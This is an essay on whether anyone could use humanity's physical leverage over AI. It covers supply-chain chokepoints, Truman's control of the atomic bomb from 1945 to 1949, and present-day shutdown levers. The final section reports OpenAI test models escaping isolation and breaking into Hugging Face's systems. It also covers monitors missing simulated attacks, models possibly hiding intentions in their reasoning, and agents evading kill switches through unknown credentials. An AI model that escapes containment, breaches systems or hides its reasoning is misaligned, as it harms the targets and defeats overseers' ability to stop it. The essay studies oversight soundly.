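# Who can decide to use humanity's leverage over AI systems?

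## What leverage do people have over AI systems, and what would a custodian of it be?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on specialised chips in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers. People mine the raw materials for the chips, make the chips, wire the buildings, generate the electricity and replace the parts that break. AI systems could not keep running or growing without this work. This physical dependence gives people leverage, which is the ability to change what AI systems do, or whether anyone builds them, by withholding something the systems need.

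Interest in this leverage comes from the expectation that future AI systems might act against human interests and might one day do without human labour. If so, people could still slow AI development, stop it or attach conditions to it in the years before AI systems can do without their labour. However, there may be nobody in a position to use this leverage.

### From the mine to the repair bench

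Globaia's *AI chain*, an online atlas of the physical supply chain behind AI, divides the chain into 109 stages. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

One such place is the area around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which produces extremely pure quartz. Chips are made from thin discs of silicon called wafers, and wafer producers first melt the silicon in crucibles made of this kind of quartz. When the remnants of Hurricane Helene disrupted both of Spruce Pine's producers in 2024, Semiconductor Digest put their joint share of the purest grade at about 95% of world supply. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a US Geological Survey summary (Goodin, 2026), reports that most uses of high-purity quartz have no economic substitute. Spruce Pine's dominance may not last, because China announced reserves of over 35 million tons in April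 2025, though in early tests that quartz was slightly less pure than Spruce Pine's.

The wafers go to chip factories, or fabs. The best known belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025) traces some of what TSMC buys: diamond saws from Japan, sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and lithography machines from the Netherlands, which print circuit patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines. In its *Strategic report* for 2025, ASML describes itself as the world's only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the smallest features. It has 5,100 suppliers of its own. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

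Refusing to sell new lithography machines would take effect slowly, because about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Refusing to service existing machines would probably hurt chipmakers sooner. According to ASML's *Customer support* page, around 10,000 employees work round the clock to keep the machines running, and a stopped machine can cost a chipmaker thousands of euros a minute.

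Finished chips need a data centre and a power supply. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that building them takes about five person-years of skilled labour per megawatt of new data centre and six per megawatt of new generation, or about 11,000 person-years for a one-gigawatt site and its power plants. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that a new AI data centre can be running in a year, while new energy infrastructure could take a decade.

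AI hardware also breaks down often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, a training run on 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) has a failure every 18 minutes. Software can often drop the faulty server and continue the run, but someone still has to repair the server. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the faults needed the vendor's repair service. If each of those failures permanently disabled a machine, a cluster that nobody repaired would lose between a fifth and nearly half of its machines in a year. That is an upper bound, since some faults clear with a restart.

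At Google, AI already does much of the hardware diagnosis. A system called HardwareDx identifies which of a machine's roughly 100 replaceable parts is at fault and prescribes a repair. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) report in *HardwareDx* that it cut downtime on GPU machines by 18.3%. Human technicians still carry out the repairs, and they are scarce. Hale (2026) reports in *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* that half of the technician jobs at US data centre firms stay advertised for over a month. Such shortages give owners a reason to automate. Wilkins (2026) writes in *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers Being Weak Job Creators* that Meta is reportedly testing robotic arms for maintenance.

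Each means of withholding is a lever, and the company, state or other body that can use it is a lever holder. Levers work at very different speeds. Cutting the power stops a data centre as soon as its backup supply runs out. A walkout by technicians would degrade its operation over months. A shortage of quartz or lithography machines would hold back the next generation of systems but leave today's running.

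### When would dependence end?

AI's physical dependence on people would end with self-sufficient AI, meaning AI joined to enough automated industry to maintain and expand itself without human input. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, set out the idea in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Her test is whether AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain power stations and buildings, and eventually mine quartz, make wafers and etch new chips. Cotra stresses that to pass, AI systems must actually be deployed in such work as well as be capable of it. An AI that could run the power grid through robots might still fail if people had kept that job for themselves.

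Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he leaves a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes. The two argued the matter out in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

Much of the disagreement between Lee and Cotra is about robots' bodies. Six years earlier, Lee had written that sidewalk delivery robots were about to be everywhere, and they still are not. A robot that replaces a person needs hands about as good as human ones, and it has to be durable, because nobody will want one that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Even starting from a good working prototype, Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable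 robots. He also expects that for most tasks a specialised machine with a person beside it will stay cheaper than a humanoid, so automation will cover 95 or 99% of a job and people will do the rest. Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their limited intelligence than by their bodies, and she expects large gains in AI's general intelligence.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about know-how. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the knowledge is held by people who tend one particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge, since chips are in short supply and automating their production is profitable, and that a good enough learner could work out the rest by trial and error. She also leaves open the possibility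 that tiny semi-biological machines, which a superintelligent system might invent, could make humanoid robots unnecessary. Lee suspects that such a new paradigm could take decades.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. If robots became really useful and demand jumped at the end of 2027, it considers output of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so quantity seems the weaker part of Lee's case. The estimate doesn't answer his doubts about hands and durability, because it assumes the leap in capability. It also assumes that people staff the factories, which would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers to make 10 million humanoids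 a year. Robots that build robots would change these estimates, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

Anyone hoping to use the leverage may need to watch for milestones that come before full self-sufficiency. Cotra calls full self-sufficiency a late milestone and expects weaker ones to matter more for policy. She asked Lee about an AI population that needed only a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee agreed that AI could in theory run a society by directing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thought it would need far more people, probably tens of millions, because mines, forests and telephone poles are scattered around the world and each needs somebody nearby.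 Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and she would like someone to count them properly.

The size of that workforce matters because refusal works only if the people who refuse are hard to replace. Cotra and Lee's exchange suggests that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep it going. People could therefore lose their leverage well before the AI stops physically depending on them. Google's technicians already work in a mild version of the earpiece arrangement when they carry out repairs that a model prescribes.

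AI's dependence on people might offer some protection even if nobody acts. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might…* (TAI stands for transformative AI) argues that an AI which killed everyone would probably not survive, since people run the grid, make the spare parts and replace GPUs that last five to seven years. To be safe, it would first have to practise running the whole supply chain, and people would be likely to notice. A reader's comment on the essay objects that it ignores obvious workarounds. One possible workaround is that an AI in no hurry to grow could keep its existing chips running for much longer. The argument also covers only what an AI would refrain from doing, so people would still have to decide whether to slow or stop AI development.

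### What would a custodian need?

Only particular people can close a data centre, not people in general. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* therefore asks who "we" are. The simplest answer would be a custodian, a single decision-maker with the authority and the practical ability to use all the important levers. A custodian would make a difference only if it were also willing to use them.

The practical ability to stop an AI model depends partly on who has its weights, the numbers that make it up. Weights are data, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A company that has kept the only copies can stop its model by ceasing to run it. The maker of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, cannot, because it doesn't control the copies. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists this capacity for replication as one of six properties that make a system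 hard to switch off. The others are a rapid rise in power, harm that nobody notices in time, backups that leave no single point of failure, other people's reliance on the system, and means of defence. To stop an open-weight model, a custodian would need control over the computers running it, wherever they were.

Someone has authority over a lever if the people who operate it, and those who suffer from its use, accept their decision. A night-shift engineer may be able to cut the power to a data centre, but without authority that is sabotage, and the owner will restore it as soon as possible. A legislature may have the right to order a shutdown but employ nobody who knows which buildings house the model. Its authority also ends at the border, while the supply chain runs through many countries.

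People may be unwilling to switch off an AI system even when it is clearly dangerous. Once firms and households rely on the system, switching it off harms them, so they have a reason to resist. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicts that this resistance will be the first obstacle in practice, and that emotional attachment to AI systems will perhaps matter as much as money.

### Stopping one system and restraining them all

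How much of this a decision-maker needs depends on the purpose. An emergency stop halts one identified AI system that is causing harm. General restraint means slowing, halting or setting conditions on advanced AI development across all major developers. Using the period of dependence would require general restraint.

A successful emergency stop is weak evidence that general restraint is possible. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, days after its release. That required one government to act on one product from one company. General restraint would have to reach every developer of frontier models, the most capable models existing at a given time, including developers in countries where the US government has no authority. It would also have to last for years, during which any developer that ignored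 it could gain on those that complied. General restraint is also harder to justify, because it means giving up income now over harm that may never come, whereas an emergency stop is meant to end harm that people can point to.

Emergencies and general restraint call for different levers. Switching off a model or cutting the power suits an emergency. Withholding chips, lithography machines or quartz suits general restraint better, because otherwise unconnected developers may depend on the same supplier. It would not help in an emergency, since existing systems would keep running without new supplies.

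The closest historical parallel to a custodian is probably the American government between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb and could decide whether to use it. Like today's leverage over AI, that advantage was large and temporary, and somebody had to choose what to do with it before it lapsed. The comparison is limited mainly because the bomb was a weapon that one state held against a rival, and the United States lost no income by keeping it in storage. Data centres and other levers over AI earn money for their owners while they run. Wen and colleagues call machine uptime a primary driver of cloud revenue, which is why Google built a model to shorten repairs. An owner who shut down a data centre to restrain AI would lose that revenue from the first hour, whatever its rivals did.

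## Who could decide about the American bomb between 1945 and 1949?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. But an atomic attack required uranium, trained people to assemble the bomb, an aircraft to carry it and someone with the right to order its use, and in 1945 different people controlled each of these. Over the next three years President Harry Truman made himself the only person with the right to order an attack, though his practical ability to launch one grew more slowly.

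### The army's bomb

During the war the army, under General Leslie Groves, ran the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the bomb. Civilian scientists at its laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapon and knew how to assemble it. The *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), begins with the army's receipt for the plutonium that the first test would use up. Groves's deputy signed it on 13 July 1945, and the material passed formally from the scientists to the army.

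The army also had wide discretion over use. On 25 July 1945 it ordered the air force to drop a first bomb on Japan and further ones as soon as they were ready, so nobody needed further approval from Truman to bomb Nagasaki. Truman withdrew this discretion on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, by ordering a halt to atomic bombing. In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces the rule that only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons back to that halt. The rule remained implicit for the next three years.

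Truman's order did not cover production, and Congress did not agree on who should run the programme until the summer of 1946. For more than a year after the war, General Groves decided how fast the country could make bombs. In January 1946 he wrote to Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, that he now had to make definite plans even though they would partly commit any later controlling body (quoted in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers*, 2002). He kept the essential scientists, finished the better reactors and shut down the less efficient ones.

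Few people could have delivered the bombs. According to Wainstein's official study, *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, the air force of 1945–46 had a few aircraft modified to carry the bomb and six specialists able to arm it. This was partly because Groves's secrecy made training programmes hard to start. Most air force leaders also thought that the bomb, though powerful, had not changed the nature of war.

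### The civilian commission takes over

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the programme from the army to a new Atomic Energy Commission, run by five full-time civilians and responsible for developing, manufacturing and keeping atomic weapons. Congress had rejected an earlier bill that would have let serving officers sit on the governing board. The armed forces got a Military Liaison Committee, through which they could follow the commission's work and argue with it.

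The president could override this arrangement. A staff study in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1952), the State Department's series of diplomatic papers, quotes the clause that let him direct the commission to deliver weapons to the forces "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". The clause gave Truman control over whether the forces had bombs, but it did not settle who could order them to drop a bomb they already had.

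The Atomic Energy Commission took over at midnight on 31 December 1946, according to its first report to Congress (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947). Its chairman, David Lilienthal, had run a large public power authority, and he served for three months without Senate confirmation. Opponents accused him of radicalism and of being soft on communism. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), dates the decisive vote in his favour to 3 April 1947, when the Senate defeated by 52 to 38 a motion to send the nominations back to committee. Lilienthal was at the White House briefing Truman on the state of the programme when the news arrived.

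Truman had overestimated the world's only atomic arsenal, and what he heard that day shocked him. The Defense Department's custody history puts the number of weapons at about 13, none of them assembled, and adds that no teams were competent to assemble them. The written report left the number blank, and Lilienthal supplied it orally. Truman's reaction suggests that nobody had given him an accurate count in the 19 months since the war.

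Hewlett and Duncan write that Truman locked the bad news in his personal safe. On 16 April he approved the year's production plan. Lilienthal again gave the figures aloud, and Truman asked him to write them in and keep the document at the commission because it was too sensitive for the White House files.

The government has since published the numbers, and the table gives the totals from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). For comparison, the Nagasaki bomb had a yield of about 20 kilotons, equal to the energy released by 20,000 tons of TNT.

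| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Combined yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |

These figures are not exact. Wainstein lists 56 weapons for 1948 and 169 for 1949. The custody history gives 13 for April 1947, but that is also the total for the whole year, so the number in April may have been lower. Even so, the United States had very few bombs for half of its monopoly and then acquired them quickly.

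Operation Sandstone, a series of three test explosions in the Pacific in April and May 1948, was the turning point. The first explosion released the energy of 37,000 tons of TNT, and the new designs made better use of scarce uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos immediately stopped making the old cores, and mass production began to replace building bombs one at a time. In mid-May, the commissioners briefed Truman on what this meant for the stockpile. According to Wellerstein, Truman said it was enough to wipe out a good part of the world.

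Very few other people could have had that conversation. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 Act, complained in a 1949 speech that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces his argument that the question was central to democratic government. Secrecy made Truman's control more complete, because most members of Congress could not judge his decisions about the weapons without knowing how many there were.

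### From an order to an explosion

In the first half of 1948, an atomic attack would have involved three organisations besides the White House. The president would have directed the Atomic Energy Commission to release the bombs. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint military body that had taken over the army's part of the Manhattan Project, would have accepted and assembled them. The air force would then have loaded them and flown them to the target.

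Lilienthal told the Pentagon in June 1948 that tests had shown an order from the president could reach Sandia, the weapons base in New Mexico, within thirty minutes. Hewlett and Duncan add that Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, did not seem to know of the procedure.

The steps after that were slow. Wainstein reports that early in 1948 the country had only two bomb-assembly teams, each of which needed 24 to 36 hours to finish one bomb. The air force's emergency plan eventually aimed to deliver 50 bombs within 46 days of the start of a war. Assembling that many would have taken the two teams between 25 and 38 days. Assembled bombs also stayed ready for only a limited time, so crews would have had to drop them soon after reaching their forward bases. General George Kenney, who led the Strategic Air Command, warned that it would take up to five days before one bomber could take off with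 a bomb, and up to thirty before a full group could attack.

For most of the American monopoly, Truman's authority over the bomb therefore far exceeded his practical ability to use it. He could forbid an atomic attack immediately, but carrying one out would have taken weeks of work by people who had mostly never done it before.

### The fight over custody

The armed forces thought the solution was to give them the bombs. They first asked for some in December 1946, during the handover to the commission, and they kept asking. In May 1948, the Military Liaison Committee defined custody as accounting for the weapons, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and research. The definition did not include the right to use them.

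The military case rested on the danger of divided command. General Kenneth Nichols, the head of the Special Weapons Project, warned in a memorandum that if two authorities controlled one function, confusion about who had to do what could lead to a failure to act, even without any ill will. He also argued that men who would have to use a weapon in battle must first have handled it, taken it apart and repaired it.

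Bradbury argued for the scientists that the bombs were intricate and that inspecting them was part of improving them. The Sandstone tests had just made almost every component in the stockpile obsolete, so any weapons the forces received would soon have to come back for rebuilding. This was a good argument in 1948, but perhaps not for much longer. Most of the commission's own scientific advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, seemed to think that soldiers could eventually learn the work. The advisers suggested handing over part of the stockpile as a compromise.

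Lilienthal preferred to argue from principle. He thought the armed forces were using a technical question to get answers to much larger ones, such as whether the country would use the bomb and against what. He was also sure of the president's support. On 15 July Truman had told James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, that he meant to keep the decision to use the bomb for himself and would not leave the timing to "some dashing lieutenant-colonel".

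The two sides met in Truman's office on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Wellerstein reconstructs the meeting from Lilienthal's diary. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the air force, compared the bomb to a product that a manufacturer improves by listening to its salesmen. Truman told him, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He said that it killed women, children and unarmed people, and that the country had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Royall objected that 98% of the atomic energy money was going on weapons, and that this made no sense if nobody was going to use them.

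Two days later Truman told his cabinet that the commission would keep the bombs. On 24 July he said publicly that custody of the bombs was a proper function of the civil authorities.

Truman's motives are debatable. Forrestal recorded that Truman attributed the refusal to the coming election and said they could reconsider it afterwards. But in April 1949, five months after he won, Truman told Oppenheimer's committee that he had decided the question and that it would stay decided for as long as he had anything to do with it. This suggests the election was not his only reason, and fits better with Wellerstein's view that Truman's feelings about Hiroshima and Nagasaki shaped his policy. Distrust of the services probably contributed too. They were quarrelling over money and missions, and in May 1948 Truman had handed each of the chiefs of staff a written reprimand. James Webb, his budget director,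 told Lilienthal that giving atomic bombs to such "competing, jealous, insubordinate" services was a terrible prospect.

Custody soon became largely a legal matter. According to the custody history, one storage site, Site Baker, had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel in 1949–50. The soldiers guarded the bombs, inspected them and did the routine maintenance. The civilians could not have stopped them from taking the weapons. Civilian custody held because the soldiers accepted the president's right to decide, which gave Truman more control than physical locks did.

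### Putting presidential authority on paper

In May 1948, almost three years after Hiroshima, the United States had no written rule on who was supposed to order the use of atomic weapons. Royall asked the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, whose decision it was. He suggested that it might belong to the president, to some other official, or to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services.

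The National Security Council answered in September with NSC-30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*. It said that the armed forces must be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and must plan accordingly, but that the decision to use them in a war belonged to the President, "when he considers such decision to be required". It also advised against seeking a decision at that time on whether, or in what circumstances, the United States would use the weapons in a future war.

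The council had several reasons for leaving this open. Nobody could foresee the circumstances of a war, so it seemed unwise to require or prohibit the use of any weapon in advance. A public debate would put a moral question to the American people before its full importance to their security was clear. Above all, the council never wanted to give the Soviet government the slightest reason to think that the United States would even consider not using the bomb, because any doubt might provoke the attack that American policy was meant to prevent.

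Truman gave the paper what Wellerstein calls tacit approval. It was the first official document to establish that the president alone decides on the use of nuclear weapons. Under it, he did not need a vote in Congress or the agreement of the Joint Chiefs or the cabinet. The paper set no policy on when he should use the weapons. Forrestal had already complained, a week after losing the argument over custody, that he could hardly do his job without knowing whether the United States would use the bomb in a war.

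Even with sole legal authority, Truman would still have faced pressure. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, Allen (1948), a State Department official who reviewed the paper, wrote that public opinion might force the use of atomic weapons even if the president opposed it, because Americans would not accept casualties that a shorter war could have prevented. His prediction was not tested during the monopoly, since the United States fought no war in those years.

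### Britain, uranium and spies

Until January 1948 Britain also had a formal say. It had begun work on an atomic bomb before the United States and had then joined the American project. In August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, under which neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. British representatives gave that consent in July 1945, before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the clause remained in force after the war.

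Truman insisted that the decision to use the bomb was his alone, but he does not seem to have understood that a treaty-like agreement limited it. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he said at a White House meeting on 16 April 1947 that he distinctly remembered Churchill telling him the agreement did not extend beyond the war. Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, explained that most of its provisions were still in force. The discussion was about sharing technical information, and nobody seems to have raised the right of consent. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee did not know about the information-sharing arrangements at all.

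Britain also had a claim on the uranium. Most of the ore came from one mine, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, and Britain and the United States bought it through a joint agency, the Combined Development Trust. Groves wanted the ore allocated by need, because American plants might otherwise have to close and Britain had no immediate use for it. The British replied that they had paid for half. In July 1946 the Americans accepted an equal split of the ore received between April and December. By April 1947 the supply looked precarious, because the mine would soon exhaust its upper levels and might have to shut for a year while workers sank a new shaft.

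The two governments settled both matters in January 1948. Britain gave up its right of consent and left the Congo's ore for 1948 and 1949 to the United States. In return it got a limited exchange of technical information. From then on no other government could legally veto an American atomic attack.

Truman no longer needed Britain's consent to order an atomic attack, but Britain still had a practical veto because he would have needed its airfields to carry out the order. American bombers could not reach most Soviet targets from home, and Wainstein describes the Strategic Air Command as totally dependent on overseas bases, mainly British ones. The two governments had no firm political agreement on using those bases for an atomic attack.

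After July 1948 the commission and the services went on quarrelling, now about how many bombs to make. The Joint Chiefs wanted many more. Lilienthal suspected that they had worked out what the factories could produce and called the result a military requirement. He could not check, because the services would not show the commission their war plans. In May 1949 he warned Truman that the Joint Chiefs might present an arbitrary demand in a form that even the president could not effectively challenge. Truman had the last word on production, but the Joint Chiefs controlled what he learned about the need for more bombs.

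Controlling the American bombs did not give anyone control over the knowledge of how to make one. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and other spies passed on further information. Soviet scientists closely followed that design in the first bomb they tested. Fuchs escaped detection under both Groves's security system and the commission's, and confessed only in January 1950. Guards could check that no bomb was missing from a store, but the design, like the weights of an AI model, could be copied without anything going missing. Buying up the Congo's uranium ore did not prevent a Soviet bomb either, because the Soviet Union found uranium in its own territory and in the parts of Europe that its army occupied.

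### What Truman did with his authority

Truman used his authority mostly to say no. He stopped the bombing in August 1945 and refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs in 1948. In the spring of 1948 he told the Atomic Energy Commission, "I certainly don't want to have to use them again, ever." But he also approved new tests and higher production, explaining that there was nothing else to do until they were sure of peace.

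Truman came closest to using the bomb as a threat during the Berlin blockade. He sent B-29 bombers, the type that had attacked Hiroshima, to Europe, but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. In September 1948 he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to decide to use them, but that nobody should doubt he would if it became necessary.

The threat may have worked. Churchill said in March 1949 that Europe would already have fallen to communism without the American bomb. His claim is hard to check because nobody knows what the Soviet Union would otherwise have done. Wainstein points out that the American force was so weak that it was very doubtful whether it could destroy the Soviet Union if it seized Western Europe, and wonders whether Soviet leaders knew this.

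Truman did much less to stop a Soviet bomb than to protect Europe. In 1946 his government proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union would not accept its terms. Truman issued no ultimatum and did not start the preventive war that some Americans urged. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes American policy just after the plan failed as watchful waiting, and says that from early 1947 to mid-1948 American nuclear diplomacy was directed more at Britain than at the Soviet Union.

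The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced it on 23 September. The American monopoly had ended without the United States using it to stop the Soviet programme. Truman had been close to a custodian by then. His legal authority was undisputed, the number of bombs had grown more than tenfold in two years, and the people who guarded and assembled them accepted his orders. Having one person able to decide did not guarantee that he would use the advantage before it ran out.

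Historians give several reasons why Truman did not. Wellerstein stresses his horror at a weapon that killed civilians and his determination not to order its use again. Wainstein puts more weight on military facts. There were few bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in reply to an attack. Intelligence was so poor that planners often had to guess at Soviet capabilities from American experience, and even finding the laboratories and reactors of a secret programme would have been hard. Almost all American political and military leaders also assumed that their country would never strike first in an atomic war. The shortage of bombs explains the inaction of 1946 and 1947 well enough, since Truman had only about a dozen unassembled weapons to threaten with. It explains less by 1949, when there were 170, though Truman still did not know whether an attack would succeed. In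 April 1949 he asked the Joint Chiefs to assess the air force's plan. The report, which cast doubt on the air force's ability to carry out the whole offensive, appeared in February 1950, almost six months after the Soviet test.

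## Who holds the means of stopping AI systems today?

A developer can stop its own models, the owner of a data centre can close the building, a utility can cut the power and a chipmaker can refuse to deliver chips. Each controls only one part of what AI systems need, so nobody has control over AI comparable to Truman's control over the American bomb by 1949.

### A map of the levers

In 2026 American politicians proposed several laws that would require an AI "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines what such a switch could be. It compares the switch to the safety systems that halt a process at a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become dangerous. AI could have many switches, at "intervention levels" that run from the chips and buildings up to the software and the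 communications through which an AI system acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. The intervention owner may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system.

Every level allows both narrow and broad action. A network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader action is more likely to stop the system but does more damage to everyone else. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its developer can block that person's address or withdraw their access. Stopping an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) that has escaped without its operator noticing may require companies that have never worked together to take several broad measures at once.

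Anyone ordering a shutdown would therefore need much more information than Truman did in 1948, when his order only had to reach one base in New Mexico. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, they would need to know where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive action that would end it is, who can take that action, how to reach them and how to check that it worked.

The table lists the main levers. The speeds are rough estimates for a holder who is willing to act and knows what to switch off.

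| Lever | Who holds it | How fast it works | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and credentials | Developers, cloud companies, any service where an agent has an account | Minutes | One user, or one agent's use of a service | The model, and accounts nobody knows about |
| The running model | Whoever runs it, often the developer | Minutes | Every copy the holder runs | Copies on other people's computers |
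| The data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Everything in the building | Copies in other buildings |
| The network | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, building operators | Minutes for one connection, much longer for all of them | Contact with the outside world | Computing inside the building |
| Electric power | Utilities and grid operators | When backup power runs out | Everything in the building | Sites with their own power |
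| New chips | Chip designers such as Nvidia, and the chipmaker TSMC | Months | Growth in computing power | Every chip already installed |
| Chip-making machines | ASML and other equipment makers | Years for new machines, sooner for servicing | Growth in chip production | Every chip already made |

### Credentials and running models

The narrowest way to stop an agent is to revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses to log in to other services. Companies already sell tools for this. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes one called Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt stays in force even if the agent tries to evade it. That can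 be true only of credentials the operator knows about, and an agent may have obtained others.

Stopping the model itself is a stronger measure. A developer that runs its own closed model can do this without anyone's permission. A powerful system runs on many computers and has no single off switch, but knowing when to stop it is harder than stopping it.

In July 2026, several models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI could have stopped its models at any time, but it began stopping the test runs only on 19 July, after a security alert. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, more than seven weeks earlier. Hugging Face announced the intrusion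 on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July.

Hugging Face did not control the models, but it did control access to its own systems. It revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

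OpenAI then changed its procedure. Software now monitors the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and pages researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, the people on call must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to Fortune, the software should send its alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. New rules also specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

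The 30-minute rule matters because it makes stopping the default. Engineers who are unsure what an alert means have to pause the run first, when they might otherwise let an expensive run continue while they investigate. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic, which would save time, but no person would then decide at the time whether to stop.

Stopping a misbehaving AI system depends on detecting the misbehaviour. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But its investigators had used hindsight to make a monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and the company accepts that future incidents may look different. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect its goals accurately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company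 designs its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to catch. According to Scribner, its monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the 40 every time. Given that difficulty, the results don't measure the normal detection rate, but they show that a developer with an excellent off switch might still not know that it needed to use it.

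### The owners of the computers

Someone else could decide to cut off some of the leading developers from the computers they use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

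Google both rents computers to Anthropic and competes with it, and so does xAI, a developer that is now part of SpaceX. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. Either company could therefore take away part of Anthropic's computing power, though it would lose the rent and probably break its contract.

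Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. If the heads of these five companies agreed to close their AI data centres, they could stop most of the world's AI computing, which no government has the power to do.

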